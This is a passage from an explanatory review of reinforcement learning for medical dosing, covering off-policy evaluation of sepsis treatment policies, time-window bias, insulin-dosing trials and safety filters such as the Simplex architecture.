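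Even with the right variables, the way a program summarises them can change the treatment it recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with the same data and learning algorithm but different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Two policies that chose at random among 25 equally common treatments would agree 4% of the time. The learned policies agreed more often than that, but a patient's treatment would still depend heavily on an arbitrary choice in the software.

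### Learning without trying anything

Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no comparable untreated patients, so the program had no evidence that minimal treatment was worse.

Offline learning makes this kind of error likely even without confounding. Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best policy. After each recorded step, they move this estimate towards

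$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Taking the maximum favours overestimated actions, and the effect can be large. Suppose that all 25 treatments are really worth 50 and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 25 estimates will then average about 70. The algorithm then carries this error back to earlier states.

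Conservative algorithms are designed to prevent this by keeping the policy close to what clinicians did. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses one such algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, which estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment in the current state and excludes any treatment whose estimated probability is below a threshold.

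Conservative Q-learning keeps every action available but lowers the estimates for those that the records don't support. In a common version, it adds this penalty to the training error:

$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{record}})\right].$$

The first term lowers all the estimates, the highest ones most, while the second raises the estimate for the action in the record. Together they lower an action's estimate if the network gives it more weight than the frequency with which clinicians chose it. If an action has 90% of the weight in the first term but clinicians chose it 2% of the time, the net downward push is proportional to $0.90 - 0.02 = 0.88$.

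A simpler restriction of this kind limited the AI Clinician to treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. According to Komorowski and colleagues, clinicians had chosen its recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and at most 5% of the time in the other 237.

These methods penalise rare treatments whether or not they are harmful. They can discourage a good treatment that few clinicians have tried, and they do nothing to discourage a common one that harms patients. Restricting the choice of treatments can also cause errors. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The program had identified patients who needed more care but had no other treatment to give them. The overuse disappeared when fluids and vasopressors were also available.

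### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

Once a program has a policy, researchers need to estimate how patients would fare under it. *Off-policy evaluation* makes this estimate from the records of patients whose clinicians chose their treatment. The standard method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen.

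Let $\tau$ be one patient's full sequence of states and actions, with return $G(\tau)$. Let $\pi_b$ be the clinicians' policy, which produced the records, and $\pi_e$ the policy under evaluation. The probability of a sequence under $\pi_e$ is

$$P_e(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The value of the new policy is the average return over sequences that it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by $P_b(\tau)$, the probability of the same sequence under the clinicians' policy, turns this into an average over sequences that clinicians did produce:

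$$V(\pi_e) = \sum_\tau P_e(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_e(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau).$$

The patient's response to a given treatment doesn't depend on who chose it, so the terms for the initial state and the transitions cancel. Only the probabilities of the decisions remain in the weight:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_e(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

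With $N$ records, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i.$$

This method needs no model of how patients respond to drugs. But the state must contain every confounder, or the transition terms would not cancel, and clinicians must sometimes have chosen every action that the new policy might choose. Researchers also have to estimate $\pi_b$, because nobody recorded how likely clinicians were to choose each action.

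Suppose a policy always chooses one dose in each state, and clinicians chose that dose 10% of the time at each of five steps. The probability that a patient's treatment matches the policy at all five steps is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Each matching patient has a weight of $1/0.1^5 = 100{,}000$, and every other patient has a weight of zero. A hospital with 10,000 records would have 0.1 matching patients on average.

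About 90% of the time, such a hospital would have no match and the estimate would be zero. If there were one match and the patient survived, with a return of 100, the estimate would be $100{,}000 \times 100 / 10{,}000 = 1{,}000$, ten times the highest return any patient can earn. The method is still *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value over many such hospitals. This doesn't help a researcher with only one set of records, who would need about 10 million patients to expect 100 matches.

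The sepsis records are harder still because they average 13 or 14 steps. Even if clinicians had a 50% chance of choosing the policy's dose at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would match the policy on all 14 steps. The reward also comes only at the last step, so a partial match gives little evidence of whether the treatment worked.

*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

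$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This keeps the estimate within the range of returns that occurred, but it introduces some bias. With one matching patient, the estimate is just that patient's outcome. Sun and Tang report an *effective sample size* to show how many patients the estimate really depends on:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

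If 999 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4.

Researchers can also make the policy easier to evaluate by changing it slightly. Sun and Tang assumed that at each step a patient receives the policy's preferred treatment with probability 0.9 and a treatment drawn from the clinicians' usual choices with probability 0.1. This avoids weights of zero, but the result applies to the blended policy, not the original. Over 20 steps, about 88% of patients would receive at least one treatment drawn from the clinicians' choices.

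Another option is to train a model that predicts the return and use importance sampling only to correct the model's errors. In this *doubly robust* method, which Riachi and colleagues describe, the estimate at each step is

$$V_{\text{DR}}(s_t) = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma V_{\text{DR}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right),$$

where $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ are the model's predictions and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step $t$. A good model leaves little to correct, so the large weights matter less. A bad model leaves large errors, and the correction again depends on the few patients who match.

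### What these estimates gave for sepsis

Gottesman and colleagues split their sepsis records at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and estimating its value from the rest. A return of 100 stood for survival and −100 for death. The spread of the unweighted estimates was many orders of magnitude wider than this range.

An estimate from the learned patient model varied much less but was far too optimistic. With 21% mortality, a discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 steps, the expected return under the clinicians' policy is about

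$$0.95^{13} \times (100 \times 0.79 - 100 \times 0.21) \approx 30.$$

If no patient died, the same formula would give about 51. The patient model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave after about seven steps, so an estimate can be stable even when its value is impossible.

The learned policy appeared to beat the clinicians' policy when evaluated with a weighted doubly robust estimator, but the uncertainty grew and the advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that used no patient model. Gottesman and colleagues distrust the first result because the doubly robust estimator retained some of the patient model's optimistic bias.

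The dispute over the AI Clinician concerned the same issue. In most of the repeated estimates by Jeter and colleagues, a policy of giving neither fluids nor vasopressors scored higher than clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues answered that when weighted importance sampling is used to evaluate this policy, it discards every patient who received either treatment, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that the same effect could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because it gave more vasopressor than clinicians did.

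Their explanation of the no-drug result is convincing, but it also reveals a weakness in the evidence for the AI Clinician. A policy can score well because of which patients remain after weighting. The AI Clinician's higher doses show that it wasn't favouring untreated patients, but the patients who happened to match its doses may still have differed from everyone else. Komorowski and colleagues also generated 500 candidate policies, each based on a different grouping of patients, and chose the one with the best lower confidence limit. Choosing the best of many uncertain estimates tends to favour lucky ones, so the result from separate patients was important.

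*EHR-MPC* (2026) recommends checking whether importance sampling agrees with a simulation of patients, since the two methods have different weaknesses. Agreement would be evidence against random error and some modelling mistakes, but weaker evidence against confounding, because a simulator trained on the same records can be wrong in the same direction.

### How time windows scramble cause and effect

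Clinicians measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore divide the records into time windows and combine the measurements and treatments in each one. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour windows.

A four-hour average can hide an hour of dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure should stay above 65 mmHg. It is 75 from 8:00 to 9:00, then drops to 50 for an hour. A clinician starts a vasopressor at 10:00, and the pressure is 70 until noon. The average from 8:00 to 12:00 is 66, which is above the threshold.

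If the program pairs this average with the treatment from the same window, the state includes two hours of blood pressure readings that the vasopressor had already raised. This is *look-ahead bias*, in which the state contains information from after the decision. A policy trained on such data will rely on information that doesn't exist yet at the bedside, and a retrospective test with the same error won't reveal the problem.

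The recommended fix is to take the state from the window before the treatment, as Sun and Tang do. But *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) shows that this creates a different error. If the patient's pressure averaged 76 from 4:00 to 8:00, the data now show a healthy patient who received a vasopressor and whose pressure then fell to 66, so the drop that prompted the treatment looks like its result.

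Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens among intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose measurement and the insulin adjustment that followed it were in the same window, windowing reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time. Longer windows made this more common and hid more episodes of high and low glucose.

To find out whether such errors affect a learned policy, they ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They modified an established simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random, and trained a policy in it to act as a competent clinician. Three offline algorithms then learned from the records of its decisions, either with their original timing or after resampling.

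Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, the two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded decisions, clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from the original timing. With four-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the original timing. Frost and colleagues trained another network to estimate each policy's return retrospectively from the records. For policies learned from windowed data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline, but their actual returns matched the baseline or fell below it.

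Filling in the gaps with extra steps every ten minutes avoided the reversed order and gave fairly accurate predictions, but the policies were still worse than those learned from the original timing. A policy trained to adjust the dose every ten minutes may choose a dose that is dangerous if it runs for two hours. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the recorded times and using a *semi-Markov* decision process, in which each step can have a different length $\Delta$ and later rewards are discounted by $\gamma^{\Delta}$.

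The simulation is strong evidence that a retrospective test can miss this failure, because the researchers could compare the test's predictions with what the policies actually did. The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis, because real clinicians don't choose at random when to act, and septic patients have far more measurements than simulated diabetics.

Sun and Tang tested the effect of step length on sepsis records. They divided the same patients' records into steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and converted each policy's doses so that they could evaluate it on data with other step lengths. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall when the estimate of clinicians' behaviour stayed fixed during training, but the pattern changed with another training method. Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because the importance sampling weight for a record is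 a product of one ratio per step. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps but 80 one-hour steps, so Sun and Tang limited the largest weights. Their results favour shorter steps, but rest on importance sampling alone because they could not try the policies.

The problem extends beyond sepsis. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 resampled their data. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past records, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

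### When to start vasopressin

The evidence is stronger when the question is narrower. Clinicians usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add it. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the program chose only whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.

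Researchers learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of the test patients would have received vasopressin, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. The median norepinephrine dose when vasopressin was started would have been 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute under the rule, compared with 0.37 for clinicians.

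In the first test, which used weighted importance sampling, the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than that of clinicians' decisions (95% confidence interval 15–52). Part of this gain may come from how the reward is defined, because vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, and the reward counts a lower norepinephrine dose as an improvement whether or not the patient does better. But the estimated gain for survival alone was also positive. In the smaller set of 628 held-out California patients, the overall difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so that test didn't show whether the rule or the clinicians did better.

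The second test compared hours in which clinicians acted as the rule advised with hours in which they didn't, after adjusting for the patient's recorded condition. The odds of death were 19% lower when they agreed. Several changes to the analysis weakened this result:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| University of Pittsburgh patients, adjusted for differences between hospitals and units | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
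| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

These results show that the rule's apparent benefit depends on choices that have nothing to do with the patients, though they don't show that the rule is harmful or useless. The loss of significance with two-hour steps is especially concerning, given the effect of resampling in the diabetes simulation.

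Confounding is the larger concern. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of each infection or on when clinicians brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. They calculated an *E-value*, the smallest association that a hidden confounder would need to have with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away. With the effect as a risk ratio $R$ above 1, the formula is

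$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

Death was common in these patients, so the square root of the odds ratio gives an approximate risk ratio. That makes $R = 1/\sqrt{0.81} \approx 1.11$ and $E \approx 1.46$, the value in the study. A hidden factor that made both agreement with the rule and survival about 46% more likely could therefore account for the whole effect. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so a hidden factor of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt control of an infection could plausibly have that large an effect.

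The researchers also looked for associations that should not exist, such as a link between the rule and whether patients died in odd- or even-numbered hours. They found none, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio in this test ran from 0.94 to 1.44, so the test could have missed a bias as large as the main effect.

The records also contain little direct evidence about the rule's exact timing. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 received it in the hour the rule chose. The rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%, so at least 56% of patients would receive a drug that their clinicians never gave them.

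Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs also give reason for caution. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87–1.04) and notes that the benefit in the vasopressin study is larger than this would suggest. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the trials mostly tested whether to give such a drug, while the learned rule concerns when to start it. Subgroup results from one earlier trial do suggest that timing and the choice of patients matter.

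A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho addresses the timing question more directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how the hospitals switch between starting vasopressin once other vasopressors reach a low dose and waiting until they reach four times that dose. Because the strategy depends on the hospital's schedule rather than how ill the patient looks, the comparison avoids most of the confounding in the records. If the lower threshold saves lives, it will support starting earlier, but it won't validate the learned rule, which also uses lactate, organ function and the time since shock began.

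## What happened when learned dosing was tried on patients?

In two hospital trials in Shanghai, learned systems recommended insulin doses that physicians approved, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. One system was about as good as senior physicians in a randomised comparison, but the trial paper doesn't describe it as reinforcement learning. The other used reinforcement learning, but its trial had only 16 patients and no comparison group.

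Studies of learned dosing provide four levels of evidence. In a *retrospective comparison*, researchers compare a policy's doses with old records. In a *clinician review*, doctors judge the policy's doses but don't use them to treat patients. In *approved dosing*, a person accepts or changes each dose before the patient receives it. In *automatic delivery*, a machine gives each dose without a person's approval. Only the last two allow the policy to affect patients, and only automatic delivery shows how it performs without that check.

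### Agreement with experts is not a patient outcome

GLUCOSE is a policy for insulin doses in the first 24 hours after heart surgery. Desman, Hong and colleagues trained it on the records of 5,228 patients (*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, 2025). They used a form of conservative Q-learning that estimates the whole range of possible returns from a dose, because an average can hide rare episodes of low glucose.

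In the retrospective comparison, GLUCOSE's estimated return was 1.29 points above the clinicians' for the internal test patients and 0.39 points above for patients from a separate database. The first figure is optimistic because the researchers trained 200 versions and kept the one that scored best on those same internal test patients.

For the clinician review, two senior endocrinologists chose the hourly doses they thought best for 20 past patients. They could see each patient's full record, including the doses the treating clinicians gave and the glucose levels that followed. GLUCOSE used only the data available at each hour. Its doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.9 units in the internal test patients, compared with 1.97 units for the treating clinicians. In the outside patients, the average difference was 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 units for the treating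 clinicians.

These figures measure agreement with an opinion. No patient received insulin on the advice of GLUCOSE or according to the reference doses, so the effect of either on patients' glucose is unknown. The average error is also a poor measure of danger. Over 24 hourly doses, an average error of 0.9 units could mean that every dose is off by 0.9 units, or that 23 doses match the reference and one is 21.6 units too high, which could kill the patient.

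The review also didn't test GLUCOSE in a closed loop. Each hour, GLUCOSE received the glucose level that had resulted from the clinicians' doses, so its own mistakes never affected the patient's later glucose levels. In the internal test patients, its doses differed most from the clinicians' when glucose was around 142 mg/dL. In those cases clinicians gave 5.9 units on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The clinicians may have given too much, or they may have known something that wasn't in the records. Desman and colleagues want to run the system in a hospital first, with nobody acting on its advice, and then test it in a clinical trial.

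Some retrospective results are worrying even though the researchers present them as a success. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a policy on the records of 12 people and reported a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL, with 64% of the time between 70 and 180. If both figures describe the same readings, those in range contribute at least $0.64 \times 70 \approx 45$ to the mean. The other readings contribute at most about 35, so at most $35/180 \approx 20\%$ of all readings can be above 180. At least 16% must then be below 70, which would be far too much low glucose for a real patient. Faulty data may partly explain this, since the paper reports that many glucose entries are close to zero.

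### The AI Clinician in London

The AI Clinician for sepsis has moved from old health records to current ones. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a "passive evaluation" in intensive care units, registered as NCT05287477. According to FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, the study is observational, with two sites and an estimated enrolment of 15. Experienced intensive-care doctors serve as evaluators, and the researchers plan to use their feedback to refine the system.

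This is a clinician review, and it can find problems that don't show up in old records, such as measurements that arrive too late to be useful. It also excludes patients who aren't receiving full active care, so that a decision to stop treatment isn't mistaken for a decision about the best dose. But with only 15 participants and no comparison of treatments, the review can't show whether the advice saves lives.

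The study's status is unclear. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists it as enrolling, while Decentrialz lists it as unknown. FindATrial's entry, last reviewed in June 2026, still shows only an estimated enrolment and no results.

### RL-DITR, from records to 16 patients

RL-DITR recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues built it from the records of 12,981 patients (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). They first trained a patient model to predict how glucose responds to treatment. They then trained the dosing policy on this model, rewarding good glucose control, while also training it to imitate clinicians so that its doses stayed within the clinicians' usual range.

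The patient model's glucose predictions were off by about 38 mg/dL on average in the internal test. A patient predicted to be at 100 mg/dL could therefore easily be at 62, below the safe limit of 70. A policy trained on such a model needs other protection against low glucose. Here, that protection came from imitating clinicians and, later, from a physician's approval.

The researchers tested RL-DITR in stages:

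- In a retrospective comparison, its doses differed from those of the treating clinicians by 1.10 units on average. This measures imitation, since a policy that copied every dose would score a perfect zero and improve nobody's treatment.
- An expert panel then set reference doses for 40 past patients. The average error was 1.18 units for RL-DITR, 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior physicians.
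- In 45 patients from another hospital, experts who didn't know the source of each plan preferred RL-DITR's to the treating physician's about 65% of the time.
- Endocrinologists next judged its recommendations at the bedside for 20 current patients. After a period of working with the system, they adopted 77.5% of them.

The team ran a treatment trial only after that, giving 16 patients five days of approved dosing. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The share of time that patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last 24. Time with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and no patient had an episode that needed clinical intervention.

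It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the policy. These patients had come to hospital to get their glucose under control, and many would probably have improved with any competent daily adjustment of their insulin. The safety evidence is also weak, because having no severe episodes in 16 patients is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% per patient, at 95% confidence. The staged approach is still a good model, since each stage gave the team a chance to find serious faults before anyone depended on the doses.

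### The randomised trial of iNCDSS

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. The trial's main strength is that it had a comparison group. For 75 patients, a system called iNCDSS recommended insulin doses for the next 24 hours, which physicians reviewed on their morning rounds. For the other 74, senior endocrinologists chose the doses. Treatment lasted five days.

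The main outcome was the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, measured by a sensor whose readings were not used to decide doses. The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that iNCDSS was worse by no more than a preset margin of 6 percentage points.

| Outcome | iNCDSS | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
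| Severe low glucose (below 40 mg/dL) | None | None |
| Ketoacidosis | None | None |

The main outcome favoured iNCDSS by 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Each day, iNCDSS patients may have spent anywhere from 39 minutes less to almost two hours more in the target glucose range. The result meets the non-inferiority margin but doesn't show that iNCDSS was better. The groups didn't differ significantly in episodes below 54 or above 360 mg/dL, and the only other adverse event Ying and colleagues mention is a bruise from a glucose sensor.

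This is much stronger evidence than the RL-DITR trial because both groups received hospital care and regular dose adjustments. But the patients didn't have severe infections, acute complications of diabetes or surgery during their stay, all of which make glucose harder to control. The three physicians who chose the comparison group's doses were also co-authors and knew which patients were theirs, though the main outcome was measured by the sensor and so was hard to influence except through treatment.

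Ying and colleagues describe iNCDSS as artificial intelligence and machine learning, never as reinforcement learning. It is easy to confuse with RL-DITR because the two share a hospital and several researchers, but the trial paper cites a different study for its algorithm. The trial is therefore good evidence for computer-recommended insulin under supervision, but shouldn't count as a randomised trial of reinforcement learning.

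### What approval by a person hides

Physicians adopted 752 of iNCDSS's 760 recommendations. The adoption rate doesn't show whether the advice was almost always good or the physicians stopped checking it closely. It also doesn't show how bad the eight recommendations they didn't adopt were. A trial in which physicians approve the doses measures the safety of the system and the physician together. If one of those eight was a tenfold overdose, the trial would have the same clean safety record, even though the system would have been dangerous without a physician.

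*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports how clinicians responded to a deep-learning system's recommended doses when these came with explanations. Junior clinicians became more accurate and more confident. Senior clinicians also became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. This is a possible concern when physicians review a system's doses, because greater confidence without greater accuracy could make them less likely to question a bad one.

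Outside hospital, patients often approve their own doses. In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) tested a system for people with type 1 diabetes, who need more insulin for a fatty meal and less for a meal before exercise. The trial-listing site Syfrah gives a target of 15 participants. Participants injected their own insulin for four months with the help of a phone app. According to trials.co, the main analysis compared the algorithm's recommendations in the last month with those in the first. This design can show whether glucose control improved as the system learned, but control could also improve because participants gained practice or paid closer attention to meals.

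A randomised trial of a different adaptive method avoids this problem. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (2025) compares an app that makes weekly recommendations with a calculator that doesn't adapt, in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes over 12 weeks. The app reduced HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.40 percentage points more than the calculator did (95% confidence interval 0.05–0.75), and there were no reports of severe low glucose. The app used a statistical method rather than reinforcement learning.

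### Anaesthesia

Computers already deliver anaesthetic drugs automatically in trials, but they follow rules that people wrote. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) randomised 52 adults having burn surgery in a trial of what they call an expert system, software that adjusts the opioid remifentanil using readings from a monitor of the body's response to pain.

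Reinforcement learning for anaesthesia has mostly been tested in simulation. In the summary table of *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (2025), all three studies that use it are simulations of propofol dosing. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (2026) applies it to patient records, with limits on the recommended infusion rates and an option to defer to the clinician. That option protects patients only if the policy defers in the cases it would get wrong, which is difficult to check without trying the doses it does recommend.

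*Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (2026) states that an anaesthetist must supervise any closed-loop algorithm. It also lists as a benefit that one anaesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. These aims conflict, because an anaesthetist who watches several patients has less time to notice a wrong dose given to any one of them.

### Automated insulin delivery

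Automatic dosing is already routine for many people with type 1 diabetes, who wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump connected by a control algorithm. Most commercial systems are hybrid closed loops, which adjust the background supply of insulin but rely on the user to announce meals (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026, *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*). They commonly use forms of PID or predictive control.

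*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AIDANET, an automated insulin delivery system in which a small neural network replaces a predictive controller. Six adults used it for a week in their daily lives, with remote safety monitoring, and spent another week on their usual commercial systems. Without meal announcements, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time.

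AIDANET's network imitates the doses of an existing controller. This makes it easier to check than a policy trained on a reward, because engineers can compare the two controllers' outputs. In a retrospective check, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's, and there were no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Rodrigues and colleagues stress that a trial with six people provides little evidence of how well the system works compared with others.

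Much of the reinforcement learning work on automatic insulin delivery uses virtual patients. Robohub describes offline policies that researchers tested in the UVA/Padova simulator because a wrong dose is so dangerous. The table shows the strongest evidence for each system in this section that has gone beyond simulation.

| System or study | Method | Strongest evidence | People |
|---|---|---|---|
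| Taku and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Retrospective comparison | Records of 12 |
| Propofol and ketamine policy | Reinforcement learning | Retrospective comparison | Records only |
| GLUCOSE | Reinforcement learning | Clinician review | 20 past patients |
| AI Clinician in London | Reinforcement learning | Clinician review, no results yet | 15 planned |
| He and colleagues | Deep learning | Clinician review | Past cases |
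| RL-DITR | Reinforcement learning and imitation | Approved dosing, no comparison group | 16 |
| Jafar and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Dosing approved by the user | 15 planned |
| iNCDSS | Machine learning | Approved dosing, randomised | 149, of whom 75 used it |
| Bayesian app | Statistical learning | Dosing approved by the user, randomised | 84 |
| AIDANET | Imitation of a controller | Automatic delivery, randomised order | 6 |
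| Hureau and colleagues | Expert system | Automatic delivery, randomised | 52 |

None of these studies let a policy trained on a reward deliver a drug automatically to a patient.

### What protects the user of an insulin pump

Automated pumps generally limit how fast they deliver insulin and how much they give at once, and they account for insulin still acting from earlier doses. They also suspend delivery when glucose is low or, in more advanced systems, when the algorithm predicts it soon will be. For example, a patient at 110 mg/dL whose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute would reach 50 mg/dL in half an hour. A predictive system would stop insulin immediately, while one that waits for 70 mg/dL would stop it 20 minutes later. Limits and thresholds differ between products.

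Suspension works well against a slightly excessive background rate but poorly against a large wrong dose. Suppose again that one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the pump normally gives one unit an hour, suspending it for two hours keeps glucose up to 80 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise be. But if the pump has just given six units for a meal that the patient doesn't eat, glucose is on course to fall by 240 mg/dL. The same suspension can offset at most a third of that, so the patient has to eat sugar or get help.

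Meals are the main obstacle to full automation, partly because a system that detects meals by itself can give a large dose for a meal that never happened. Across the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, the median precision was 93%, so about 7 in 100 detected meals were false. At three detections a day, that means a false detection about every five days. Detection also typically took 25 to 40 minutes, by which time glucose from a real meal is already rising. Waiting for more evidence would reduce false alarms but delay the insulin further.

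A learned policy could run within the same limits, but it would still choose every dose below the cap. The pump would therefore also have to limit the total insulin still acting, using an estimate that suits the patient.

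## Can a separate safety layer stop unsafe actions as they happen?

A *safety filter* can keep a plant within set limits whatever the policy outputs, but only if it has an adequate model of the plant, reliable measurements and actuators strong enough to make its corrections. It checks each action the policy proposes and either passes it to the plant or changes it. Unlike PACMAN's fixed command ranges on DIII-D, it uses the plant's current state to predict each action's effect.

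### Why only the filter needs a proof

Suppose the plant starts in a set of states $C$ and a fallback controller can keep it there. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the policy's action would produce. It allows the action if that state is in $C$ and otherwise uses the fallback. Either way, the plant is in $C$ at the next step, and repeating the argument shows that it stays in $C$ at every later step.

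This argument doesn't depend on how the policy works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, verification gets no harder as the policy becomes more complex, and engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the policy itself. Marzari and colleagues write that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since somebody must now show that $C$ is invariant and that the predictions are right. This is usually easier, because the filter and the fallback have to be safe but don't have to perform well.

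### Switching to a fallback controller

The *Simplex architecture* has three parts: the policy, a simpler fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses which of the two controls the plant. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback doesn't need to be able to do the policy's job.

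In the earlier insulin pump example, glucose must not fall below 70 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40. The patient is at 130 with half a unit still to act, and the policy proposes 2 more units. Glucose would settle at $130 - 40 \times 2.5 = 30$, so the decision module rejects the dose. The fallback gives no more insulin, and glucose settles at 110.

The decision module can check the predicted state in two ways. It can look the state up in a set that engineers computed beforehand, which is fast but may be impractical for a complicated plant. Or it can simulate the fallback from that state to check whether the fallback could still take over safely. Simulation avoids computing a large set, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

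The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, simulates the path the aircraft would follow during its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain data plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre, and it ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Here a human pilot takes the place of the policy, but the logic would be the same for a neural network.

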